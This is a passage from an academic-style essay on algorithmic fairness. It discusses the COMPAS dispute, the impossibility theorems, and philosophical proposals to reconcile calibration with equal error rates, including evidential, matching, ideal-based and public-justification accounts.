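Fairness in prediction seems to meet Gallie's first five conditions. The last two, which he added to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a muddle in which people use one word for two concepts, are much harder to apply. It isn't obvious what exemplar ProPublica and Northpointe shared. The best candidate is Aristotle's maxim about treating like cases alike, but *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that this maxim is only the constant part of justice. The other part is "a shifting or varying criterion" for deciding which cases are alike, and the two sides disagreed about that criterion.

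The main doubt about Gallie's account concerns the shared exemplar. Without one, people who seem to disagree about fairness may just be using the word for different things. If they do share one, they can ask which use of the word is most faithful to it. That question might have a best answer, in which case the dispute could end, at least in principle. Gallie could reply that an exemplar may have several good features that people can reasonably develop in different directions. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that no ranking of those features is best, which is the point in dispute.

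The seventh condition is doubtful as well. Competing criteria left testing researchers in the 1970s without an agreed method, and computer scientists later reintroduced several of them. Cole's criterion, for example, returned in 2016 under the name equality of opportunity. Researchers have since learned much more about how the criteria conflict, but that isn't the same as understanding better what fairness requires.

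The evidence fits part of Gallie's picture. Researchers who compared AI policy documents for the Council of Europe found that justice and fairness varied less between documents than any other principles. As *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* observes, this agreement disappears once people have to say what fairness means in practice. That could happen because people share an abstract idea and rank its parts differently, but it could also happen because they share only a word that everybody likes.

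In a related argument that Kong reports, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach say that people cannot observe fairness directly and have to infer it from things they can measure. Which measurements people accept depends on their theory of justice, so more measurement has not ended the disagreement. Better theories of justice might still reduce it. On Gallie's view, by contrast, no argument will ever convince everyone, though a good one may give a particular person reason to change sides.

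### Values without a common scale

Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, consider a different explanation, that the values behind the criteria are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Such values may still be comparable. One can ask whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, for example, even though creativity has no units. But one can't compare the number 54 with the colour green for tastiness, because neither has a taste.

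Their main example is a company that wants to hire an ethicist. Alex is a philosopher with many well-cited publications, and Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethics at leading companies. The recruiters cannot say either is better. If the two were equal, one more publication would make Alex better, but it seems odd that a single paper should decide between such different people. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", which means they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

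The same test works for fairness. Recall tool X, which comes close to predictive parity, and tool Y, which has similar false positive rates across groups. Suppose a judge has thought hard and cannot say which is fairer. Someone then improves tool X slightly, so that the ratio of the groups' predictive values rises from 0.95 to 0.96. If the judge still cannot say which is fairer, she does not regard the original tools as exactly equal. Philosophers explain such cases in at least three ways, each with different advice for the judge:

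- **Ignorance.** One of the tools is fairer, or they are exactly equal, and the judge does not yet know which. She should keep investigating.
- **Parity.** The tools are on a par, so no further fact about fairness will decide between them. She has to commit herself to one of the values, or leave the choice to a political process.
- **Clumpiness.** Fairness comes in broad grades, like marks on an essay. If both tools get the same grade they count as equally fair, despite the small improvement, and she may choose either.

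Sahlgren and Laitinen are wary of treating every conflict between criteria as a case of parity, because fairness itself would then never give a reason to resolve a conflict one way rather than another. A prioritarian would deny this and say that fairness requires the tool that is better for the worst-off. They also point out that some of the conflicts depend on circumstances, since the criteria become compatible if groups have the same base rates. The criteria might then all contribute to one overall value of fairness.

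This last point does not show that the values share a scale. If base rates were equal and one tool could meet both criteria, the judge would not need to weigh them, but she might still be unable to say how much gain in one would make up for a loss in the other.

In 1971 Darlington suggested that policymakers state how much of a test's accuracy they would give up to benefit a disadvantaged group, and then choose the test that did best by that standard. This lets one person make consistent choices, but it doesn't create agreement, because two people can choose different amounts and the method gives neither a reason to accept the other's.

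Parity would explain why argument doesn't settle the dispute, but it doesn't fit how people behave in it. Someone who thought tools X and Y were on a par should accept that a court may reasonably use either. But in the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica and Northpointe each thought the other was wrong, not that it had made a different but acceptable choice. If the criteria are on a par, both sides overestimated the strength of their case, and we need a further explanation of why the dispute persists, such as loyalty to a side or the interests at stake.

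### What the theorems add

The disagreement came before the impossibility results. Cleary and Thorndike had proposed rival criteria before Darlington proved that the criteria conflict, and ProPublica and Northpointe had taken their positions before the new proofs appeared. *Bias in the Machine?* describes the COMPAS dispute as one about "which conception of fairness ought to govern decisions about human liberty", and people can disagree about that without knowing any theorem.

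According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), people who discussed COMPAS mostly either tried to reconcile the two sides' definitions of fairness or insisted that one was correct. The proofs showed that full reconciliation is usually impossible when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. People can often live with a disagreement if it has no practical effect. A couple who disagree about whether a flat should be cheap or close to work don't have to settle the matter if they find one that is both. Similarly, if both groups of defendants in Broward County had been rearrested at the same rate, one tool could in principle have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. When the rates differ, any useful tool is likely to leave at least one of them with a complaint.

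People who accept the theorems still disagree about whether they make fairness unattainable. In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), Sahlgren argues that this disagreement rests on deeper ones, and he is cautiously optimistic. He borrows a distinction from political philosophy between hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, and soft ones, such as institutions and budgets, which people can change. The theorems are a hard constraint, but only soft constraints keep the base rates unequal. A society could therefore make both sufficiency and separation achievable over time by reducing the inequalities behind those base rates. A tool designed for one locality may be able to satisfy both sooner, since groups within a small population can be more alike.

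Erman, Furendal and Möller reply in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that one can satisfy almost any ideal by applying it to a small enough area. A tool that covers a larger population might do more for fairness overall even if it fails one of the criteria. They also ask which differences in base rates matter, since nobody would worry about a difference between people with large and small feet. Most importantly, knowing that a goal is feasible in twenty years does not show what to do until then. Sahlgren and his critics can agree about what is possible and still disagree about how much unfairness to accept now for the sake of later improvement.

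### Does persistence show that there is no correct answer?

The dispute may have lasted this long because it has no correct answer. The people involved are often well informed, and they agree about the data and the proofs, so if there were a fact about which criterion fairness requires, one might expect some of them to have found it by now. Perhaps "fair" only expresses what a speaker approves of, or describes a tool that people invented to get along. An invented tool could include conflicting demands, so the impossibility results would be no surprise.

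Philosophers have had a similar debate about population ethics, which compares possible future populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Proofs show that several very plausible principles there cannot all be true. Some philosophers think this threatens the idea that there are moral facts, and others think it is a reason to distrust moral intuitions in general. *Impossible Ethics* (Moberger 2024) argues that neither conclusion follows.

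He compares a contradiction in arithmetic with a lottery. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4, people would have good reason to distrust all their beliefs about arithmetic. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true, since one ticket will win, yet people are still extremely reliable at picking out losing tickets. A contradiction within a set of plausible beliefs therefore does not always show that the method behind them is unreliable. Moberger adds that if one belief in the set is less compelling and rests on different grounds from the others, people can give it up without casting doubt on the rest.

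The claims that fairness always requires calibration and that it always requires equal error rates rest on different grounds. Calibration concerns what a score means to the person who uses it, and equal error rates concern the burden of mistakes, so someone can give up one claim and keep the other. The analogy with Moberger's argument is limited, however, because that argument is about inconsistent intuitions, which one person can hold alone. Why the fairness dispute has lasted is a separate problem, since lasting disagreement involves people who each have a consistent view.

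Lasting disagreement is weaker evidence than it may seem that a question has no correct answer. People can disagree for a long time about a question that has one, because the question is difficult or because they stand to gain from a particular answer. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether moral facts exist. If lasting disagreement proved that a question has no correct answer, "There are no moral facts" would not be correct either.

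The argument has also not been continuous in the sixty years since Cleary's paper. Most testing researchers abandoned the question in the late 1970s, and many of the people who took it up again after 2010 came from another discipline. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence that argument cannot settle the question than it would be if the same community had worked on it throughout.

Argument has made some progress. Hedden's critics accept that his coin-reading algorithm is fair even though its false positive rates differ between the rooms, but they dispute what this implies for people. Hardly anyone would defend a court that equalized error rates by deliberately making more mistakes about one group without helping anyone. These points of agreement are hard to explain if judgements about fairness only express preferences that argument cannot change, though they don't determine which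 criterion a court should use.

Pluralists argue instead that several conceptions of fairness are sound, so people who weigh them differently may keep disagreeing about COMPAS however long they argue. Some answers can still be wrong on this view. We can't tell whether pluralists are right just from the fact that the disagreement persists.

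## Can one account of fairness accommodate the rival views?

Pluralists accept that several conceptions of fairness are sound, but that alone does not tell a court what to do with COMPAS. An ecumenical account of fairness is one that people with different conceptions could accept, because it gives each conception a place. Three tests help to judge whether a proposal succeeds:

- **Recognition.** Each side can find its own concern in the account. ProPublica's concern was that false alarms were more common for Black defendants, and Northpointe's was that a score should indicate the same risk whatever a defendant's race.
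- **Verdicts.** The account helps to settle disputed cases, including whether COMPAS was fair.
- **Neutrality.** The account does not quietly assume one side's conception of fairness.

An account of fairness can easily pass some of these tests by failing another. Defining fairness as giving people their due offends neither side but doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair. Someone could settle that by defining fairness as calibration and calling ProPublica's complaint a matter of social justice, but only by assuming that Northpointe was right. A neutral account may still imply that one side is wrong, as long as it does so for reasons that side could accept.

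### Fairness criteria as evidence

Fleisher argues that a tool can violate a fairness criterion and still be fair, or satisfy one and still be unfair, although people often assume otherwise. On his view, even calibration, which Hedden's coin example did not rule out, is not necessary for fairness. He imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint, where Black homeowners are more likely to have it. Treatment is cheap and a missed case could poison a child, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10 and treats them all. Among houses that score 10, those with Black owners are then more likely to have lead paint than those with white owners. This violates even the weak form of calibration, but nobody has reason to complain.

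Calibration isn't sufficient for fairness either. In an example that Fleisher takes from Eva, a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants scores everyone by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants in each postcode default equally often, a given score means the same risk of default for both groups, even though the bank chose the method to discriminate.

Fleisher concludes that satisfying or violating a fairness criterion is only evidence about whether a system is fair. He compares this evidence to a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon, which are evidence of guilt even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's knife can be stolen.

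#### How background knowledge matters

On this account, an auditor uses the moral principles that apply to a case and the known facts about it to work out what results a fair system would produce. Different results are evidence that the system is unfair or that the auditor has misunderstood the facts.

Fleisher assumes that the support a finding gives to a hypothesis depends on how probable the finding would be if the hypothesis were true. In the usual mathematical form, an auditor who finds a large gap in false positive rates should update the odds that a tool is unfair as follows:

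new odds = old odds × P(gap | unfair) / P(gap | fair)

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the tool is unfair, and expects such a gap in 80 percent of unfair tools and 20 percent of fair ones. Finding a gap raises the odds of unfairness to 4 to 1. The auditor then learns that the tool is calibrated and that the groups' base rates are far apart. If 95 percent of such tools would have a gap whether they were fair or not, the gap is no longer evidence of unfairness, and the odds return to even.

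Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Fleisher's example is a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair tool of this kind should give Black and white users equally good information, so one would expect it to be calibrated. If repayment rates differ between the groups, one would also expect false positive rates to differ, so that difference is not evidence that the tool is unfair.

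A finding can also be outweighed and still be evidence. Lisa's coat on the rack is some evidence that she is in the office, but a trustworthy colleague's report that she is away is stronger evidence that she isn't. If fairness required both calibration and equal error rates, almost no useful tool could be fair to groups with different base rates. The conflict between these criteria no longer looks paradoxical if they are treated as evidence about fairness, since two pieces of evidence can conflict.

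Fleisher applies this to COMPAS and judges it unfair. He counts its calibration as some evidence of fairness, but thinks the unequal false positive rates outweigh it because they show who bears the burden of needless imprisonment. He adds that the difference in rearrest rates, which prevents the tool from meeting both criteria, is itself evidence of injustice.

Northpointe could use the same method and reach the opposite verdict. It knew that base rates differed and that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, so it could treat the unequal false positive rates like those of the credit score. Fleisher expects equal false positive rates because he imagines a criminal justice system that is fair as a whole, including in how the police make arrests, whereas Northpointe would imagine a fair tool in a county with the existing arrest rates. They would therefore disagree about P(gap | fair), and more data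 about COMPAS cannot resolve that disagreement because it is about what "fair" means.

The evidence account does well on recognition, since it gives both criteria a role. It is also reasonably neutral, because Fleisher designed it to work with several theories of fairness, such as equality of opportunity or the view that people must be able to accept the principles behind their treatment. It therefore can't be used to judge COMPAS until someone supplies a theory. It can end disputes between people who share a theory but misread a statistic. Other disputes become disagreements about what a fair system's results would look like.

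Some defendants would also say that the unequal burden is itself a wrong, not just evidence of one. Fleisher considers a similar view, that violating a criterion in itself makes a system less fair. He objects that the same statistics can result from deliberate discrimination or from an innocent process, so they are unlikely to explain what is wrong. His objection is convincing for the coins but less so for jail, where people may object to an unequal burden whatever caused it.

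Both sides could accept Fleisher's warning about news management, his term for changing the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. An example would be raising white defendants' scores until the false positive rates matched.

#### Fleisher's objections to contextualism

Contextualists also hope to accommodate every criterion, by assigning each to the settings where it applies. Fleisher objects that this adds kinds of fairness in order to keep some statistical criteria, when the reasons for believing in several kinds should come from moral argument.

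Fleisher's more serious objection is that there are counterexamples within a single setting. Loi and colleagues hold that separation is required when a city pays children who would otherwise drop out of school. Fleisher imagines that the school directs more of the money to Black students to redress past discrimination. Among students who would have stayed in school anyway, Black students are then more likely to receive money, so separation fails, but he considers the policy entirely fair. An auditor who did not know the school's aim would still have been right to treat the disparity as a warning.

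He suggests that paying every student would be another counterexample, but separation would still hold, because every group would have a false positive rate of 100 percent and a false negative rate of zero. The objection to this example of contextualism therefore rests mainly on the case of affirmative action. Loi and colleagues could answer that past discrimination helps justify a payment in that case, so the students whom separation compares no longer have equal claims. Fleisher thinks that redrawing contexts in this way makes contextualism look even more ad hoc.

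Margaret Mitchell, whose chapter is paired with Narayanan's in the volume edited by Nyholm and colleagues, also emphasizes context. She denies that there is a "Platonic" definition of fairness and argues that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts". Her view can accommodate people who favour different criteria in different settings, but ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the same tool in the same county.

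### Comparing matched defendants

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, keeps both equalized odds and predictive parity but changes which people are compared. He borrows matching, a method researchers use when they cannot run an experiment. To find out whether a drug works, for example, they might compare each patient who took it with a similar patient who did not. Beigang proposes to match members of different groups who are alike in the relevant traits, and to require both criteria to hold among the matched people.

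For example, suppose that 60 percent of people with several previous convictions are arrested again, compared with 20 percent of people with few or none, and that these rates are the same in both groups. A tool flags everyone with several convictions and nobody else. The last two columns of the table include only people who have a counterpart with a similar record in the other group.

| | Group A, everyone | Group B, everyone | Group A, matched | Group B, matched |
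|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several convictions, all flagged | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Few or no convictions, none flagged | 400 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| People with a new arrest | 440 | 280 | 200 | 200 |
| Base rate | 44% | 28% | 33% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 57% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Across the whole population, the tool meets predictive parity but is far from equalized odds. Among the matched people it meets both, because matching has made the base rates equal. Chouldechova's theorem still holds, but it applies only when base rates differ, so Beigang avoids the conflict by applying the criteria to the matched people.

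Matching can still reveal a biased tool. If the tool also flagged half of the people in group A with few or no convictions, the false positive rate among matched people would be 60 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The predictive values would be 40 percent in group A and 60 percent in group B, so both criteria would fail. But even among matched people, a tool can meet one criterion and fail the other. If the tool instead flagged only a random half of the people in group B with several convictions, 60 percent of its flags would be correct in each group, but group B's false positive rate would fall to 10 percent.

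The method also depends on matching people on everything that affects the outcome. If people with the same record are rearrested at different rates in the two groups, matching does not equalize the base rates, and the conflict returns.

#### Matching in the COMPAS data

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues tried this on the Broward County records in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (2024). For one type of charge at a time, they matched Black and white defendants by sex, age (in three bands) and number of previous convictions (none, one, or more than one). They balanced the groups by removing surplus records or adding records to the smaller group. The table shows the gaps between Black and white defendants in percentage points.

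| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, before matching | 16.1 | 19.7 | 8.2 |
| Battery, after removing records | 11.1 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Theft, before matching | 16.4 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Theft, after adding records | 9.3 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

Matching narrowed the gaps in error rates but did not close them, and Honenberger and colleagues conclude that this strengthens the case that COMPAS is unfair by the standard of equalized odds. But their matching was coarse. Someone with two previous convictions could match someone with twenty, so part of the remaining gap may reflect differences in criminal records. A closer match on age, sex, charge and number of convictions reduced the gap in false positive rates to 8.4 points, but it repeated some records up to seven times and produced a sample so unlike the original that Honenberger and colleagues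 advise against using it.

COMPAS does not use race, so two defendants with identical inputs get the same score. Matching defendants across the two racial groups on all the tool's inputs would therefore give both groups identical scores. ProPublica's complaint would shrink or disappear, because the comparison would leave out the differences in records that helped produce the disparity. Northpointe would consider this the right comparison, but ProPublica could reply that those differences are part of the problem. Beigang's proposal is therefore neutral only if both sides agree on which traits to match.

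#### Can race be separated from the traits?

Honenberger and colleagues raise this difficulty about previous convictions. Suppose the police record three-quarters of the offences that Black residents commit but only half of those that white residents commit. A Black defendant with three recorded offences would have committed about four, and a white defendant with three would have committed about six. Matching pairs them as if they were alike, so it underestimates how harshly the tool treats the Black defendant.

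Better records could resolve that objection, but Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a more fundamental one about social categories such as sex and race, which better records could not resolve. They argue that one cannot vary only a person's race or sex while holding their other traits fixed, because some of those traits partly make up the category. If exposure to heavy policing is part of being Black, then comparing Black and white defendants with the same police records leaves out part of what race is.

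In his thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of allocations. He could therefore say that a prediction is fair even if a decision that relies on it adds to the effects of unjust policing. This would accommodate ProPublica's concern as an objection to decisions, but in *Machine Bias* ProPublica objected to the scores.

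Plecko and Bareinboim similarly use a legal concept in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They argue that demographic parity and predictive parity lie on one spectrum, and that where a case falls depends on business necessity, a defence employers can use in discrimination cases. Roughly, the more differences between groups one accepts as necessary grounds for a decision, the further one moves from demographic parity towards predictive parity.

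Both proposals reduce disagreement among people who share a view about which traits may affect a decision but thought the mathematics forced them to give up one fairness criterion. People who disagree about whether a court may rely on arrest records would now argue about which traits to allow.

### The ideals behind the criteria

Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests comparing criteria by asking what perfect fairness would be according to each. A score is perfectly fair by some criterion if it meets that criterion for every possible way of dividing up the population. One way is to put each person in a group of one, which makes the ideals easy to work out:

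- **Calibration.** Only perfect prediction meets it in every group, so that is the ideal.
- **Equalized odds.** Stewart uses the version that compares average scores. Any two people with the same outcome must have the same score, so the ideal is to treat like cases alike.
- **Sufficiency.** Any two people with the same score must have the same outcome, so people with different outcomes must have different scores. The ideal is to treat unlike cases differently.

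Aristotle's maxim is that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently. According to Stewart's analysis, equalized odds serves one half of the maxim and sufficiency the other, so both sides of the COMPAS dispute can find their concern in it. Perfect prediction satisfies both criteria.

Stewart thinks that perfect prediction is enough to make an assessment fair, but that treating like cases alike is not, and neither is treating unlike cases differently. An assessment can treat like cases alike by giving everybody a score of 0.5, or by giving everyone who will reoffend one score and everyone who won't a higher one. It can treat unlike cases differently by giving each person a different score, even if every Black person's score is higher than every white person's.

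The method can also separate criteria that otherwise look similar. Applied to individuals, Eva's base rate tracking requires someone who has the outcome to score 1 higher than someone who doesn't, which again means perfect prediction. A variant that compares ratios instead of differences would allow a score of 0.3 for everyone who has the outcome, as long as everyone else scored 0. Stewart suggests that this may support the original version.

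His approach helps less with a tool that makes mistakes. In his example, three Black people each score 2/3 and two of them have the outcome, while three white people each score 1/3 and one of them has the outcome. The score is calibrated, but the Black person without the outcome scores twice as high as the two white people without it. The score is unfair under all three ideals because people with different outcomes share it. COMPAS is unfair under them for the same reason, so the ideals cannot settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

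Stewart compares judging a criterion by its ideal to checking that a statistical method would at least give good results with unlimited data. If calibration has the best ideal, that counts in its favour. But ProPublica could reply that a calibrated score may be far from perfect, and that the dispute is about how an imperfect tool should distribute its mistakes. The proposal helps people discard criteria with unattractive ideals, but defenders of the remaining criteria can still disagree about how much a criterion's behaviour under perfect prediction matters to a court whose predictions will never be perfect.

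### Keeping the conflicting criteria

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should measure several conflicting fairness criteria at once and train their models on them, rather than try to remove the conflict. One of their reasons is that people's values conflict, so dropping a criterion ignores the people who care about it. For example, a court that considered only predictive values and false negative rates would leave out ProPublica's concern with false positives.

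They also compare fairness to Wittgenstein's example of games. Chess and football have rules, and chess and tag have winners and losers, but no single feature makes all of them games. If fairness is similar, each criterion captures only some of its features, much as a single test captures only part of a person's intelligence.

Finally, they expect conflicting aims to make models more reliable by preventing them from exploiting quirks of one measure. They cite a method for handling conflicts in training that improved a model's image labelling by 2.3 percentage points and also improved its distance estimates. This is weak evidence about fairness criteria, because a model could in principle do both of those tasks perfectly, whereas the theorems show that an imperfect tool cannot meet certain fairness criteria together.

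Dai and Xiao do not think every conflict is severe in practice. They cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that if a tool meets demographic parity, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates. In ProPublica's data, that minimum is 12 percentage points. COMPAS's error rates for the two groups, 36 and 33 percent, already add up to 69 points, so this proof does not show that demographic parity would have made the tool less accurate.

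One proposal is to decide how much inconsistency to accept instead of requiring exact equality. COMPAS had a gap of 22 percentage points in false positive rates and 4 in predictive values, so it fails if the tolerance for each is 5 points and passes if it is 25. Northpointe would presumably want a narrow tolerance for predictive values and a wide one for false positive rates, and ProPublica the reverse. The proposal does very well on recognition, but it moves the dispute from which criterion to use to how wide the tolerances should be.

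It is also less neutral than it looks, because it assumes pluralism. Hedden would say that a criterion his coin-reading algorithm violates should not influence a tool's design just because some people like it. And contrary to what Dai and Xiao suggest, not every criterion expresses the values of some social group, since Petersen and Novick did not even recommend theirs.

#### Equal concession

People who keep several criteria need a principle for trading them off. *Fairness as Equal Concession* (Van Nood and Yeomans, 2021) adapts one from the philosopher Christopher McMahon. In any shared arrangement, people give up some of what they want. On this account, the arrangement is fair when everyone has given up about the same amount, judged from each person's own perspective and not by a neutral observer.

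Van Nood and Yeomans add that people's earlier concessions count. They think COMPAS seems unfair partly because Black Americans have already conceded too much in past sentencing and probation decisions, and a tool that relies on records of those decisions continues the pattern. In their view, a new tool should help reverse it.

Northpointe could accept equal concession as an ideal and still count concessions differently. It might include what the victims of released defendants give up, or say that a judge should consider only the risk a defendant poses now. The principle makes people say what they are asking others to bear, which may help those who had seen an opponent's criterion as a simple mistake. But they still have to weigh needless detention against preventable crime and decide how many past decisions to include. Van Nood and Yeomans accept that people must work out what equal concession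 means in each case, and that reasonable disagreement about fairness will always be possible.

### Bias that nobody could reasonably deny

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* starts from lasting disagreement about fairness. Calling an algorithm biased usually implies that somebody should fix it, stop using it or compensate the people it harmed. The paper argues that when people make this charge while exercising power over others, or trying to, the charge must be one that nobody can reasonably disagree with. Otherwise they impose their will on others instead of treating them as moral equals. The requirement covers laws, official guidelines and protest campaigns, but not a philosophy seminar or a chief executive's decision about her own company's product.

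Two people disagree reasonably, on the paper's definition, if four things are true:

- Their disagreement is rational.
- It would persist even if both reasoned flawlessly.
- Their evidence is equally good.
- Both have adequate moral motivation.

This standard is demanding. For instance, someone who objects to schools teaching evolution has made a mistake in reasoning or lacks some evidence, so the objection is not reasonable.

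A person may then call an algorithm biased against a group only if three conditions hold. The algorithm must be less accurate for that group. Its use must be unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory of distributive justice. Finally, nobody could reasonably deny that the injustice resulted from its users neglecting their responsibilities.

The paper illustrates this with screening for diabetic eye disease. Trained staff detect 90 percent of serious cases. Suppose an algorithm detects 97 percent of them in one ethnic minority and 100 percent in everyone else. It helps both groups but makes them less equal. Egalitarians will object to the inequality, but sufficientarians, who think justice requires only that everyone have enough, can find nothing unjust in it. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the algorithm is biased.

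If the algorithm detects only 89 percent of cases in the minority group, doctors who use it for everyone give minority patients worse care than they had before. Egalitarians can object to the inequality, sufficientarians to care that falls below an acceptable standard, and libertarians to the deception of patients who expected at least the usual standard. Of these proposals, this one accommodates the rival views most successfully, because people reach the same verdict without having to agree on a theory of justice.

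The condition about responsibility matters when an injustice began elsewhere. In another version of the case, members of the minority have insecure jobs, partly because of discrimination, and often cannot take time off for screening. The better algorithm finds more of their cases, but their share of all referrals falls from 7.3 to 7.1 percent because other people benefit more. The paper holds that one could reasonably deny that doctors act wrongly by using it, since fixing the labour market may not be their responsibility.

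#### The advantage of the least demanding view

An obvious objection is that the least demanding view always prevails, because people with stricter theories have to withhold the charge of bias if even one reasonable theory permits an inequality. The paper concedes this but argues that it does not excuse obvious discrimination. Libertarians who see nothing wrong with a bank that rejects Black applicants but accepts equally risky white ones would have to show that this neither harms nor disrespects anyone, or that such harm and disrespect are not wrong. The paper suggests that they probably cannot. It adds that libertarians can be strict about governments, since many regard taxation for welfare as wrongful and would condemn any inequality in how a state distributes the money.

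The reply works for the bank, but it depends on treating one libertarian view as unreasonable, partly because of that view's implausible consequences. Egalitarians could say the same about theories that permit large inequalities. People who disagree about justice would then argue about whose theory is reasonable, without a more neutral standard for settling that.

The test is hard to apply to COMPAS because accuracy can be measured in different ways. The tool was almost as accurate overall for Black defendants as for white defendants, and its flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants. Black defendants show a large disadvantage only when the comparison is limited to people who did not reoffend. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about whether COMPAS was less accurate for Black defendants in the relevant sense. A judge could also say, like the doctors, that correcting unequal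 policing is someone else's responsibility. Campaigners against the tool would probably have to stop calling it "biased", while the county could keep using the tool.

That result looks one-sided because a judge who jails a defendant exercises far more power over him than campaigners do over the county. If power requires a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, detention requires one too. Some people think only a proven crime can justify locking someone up, and nothing in the paper's definition makes that view unreasonable. Defenders of COMPAS would have to show that this view is unreasonable, which seems at least as hard as showing that the tool is fair.
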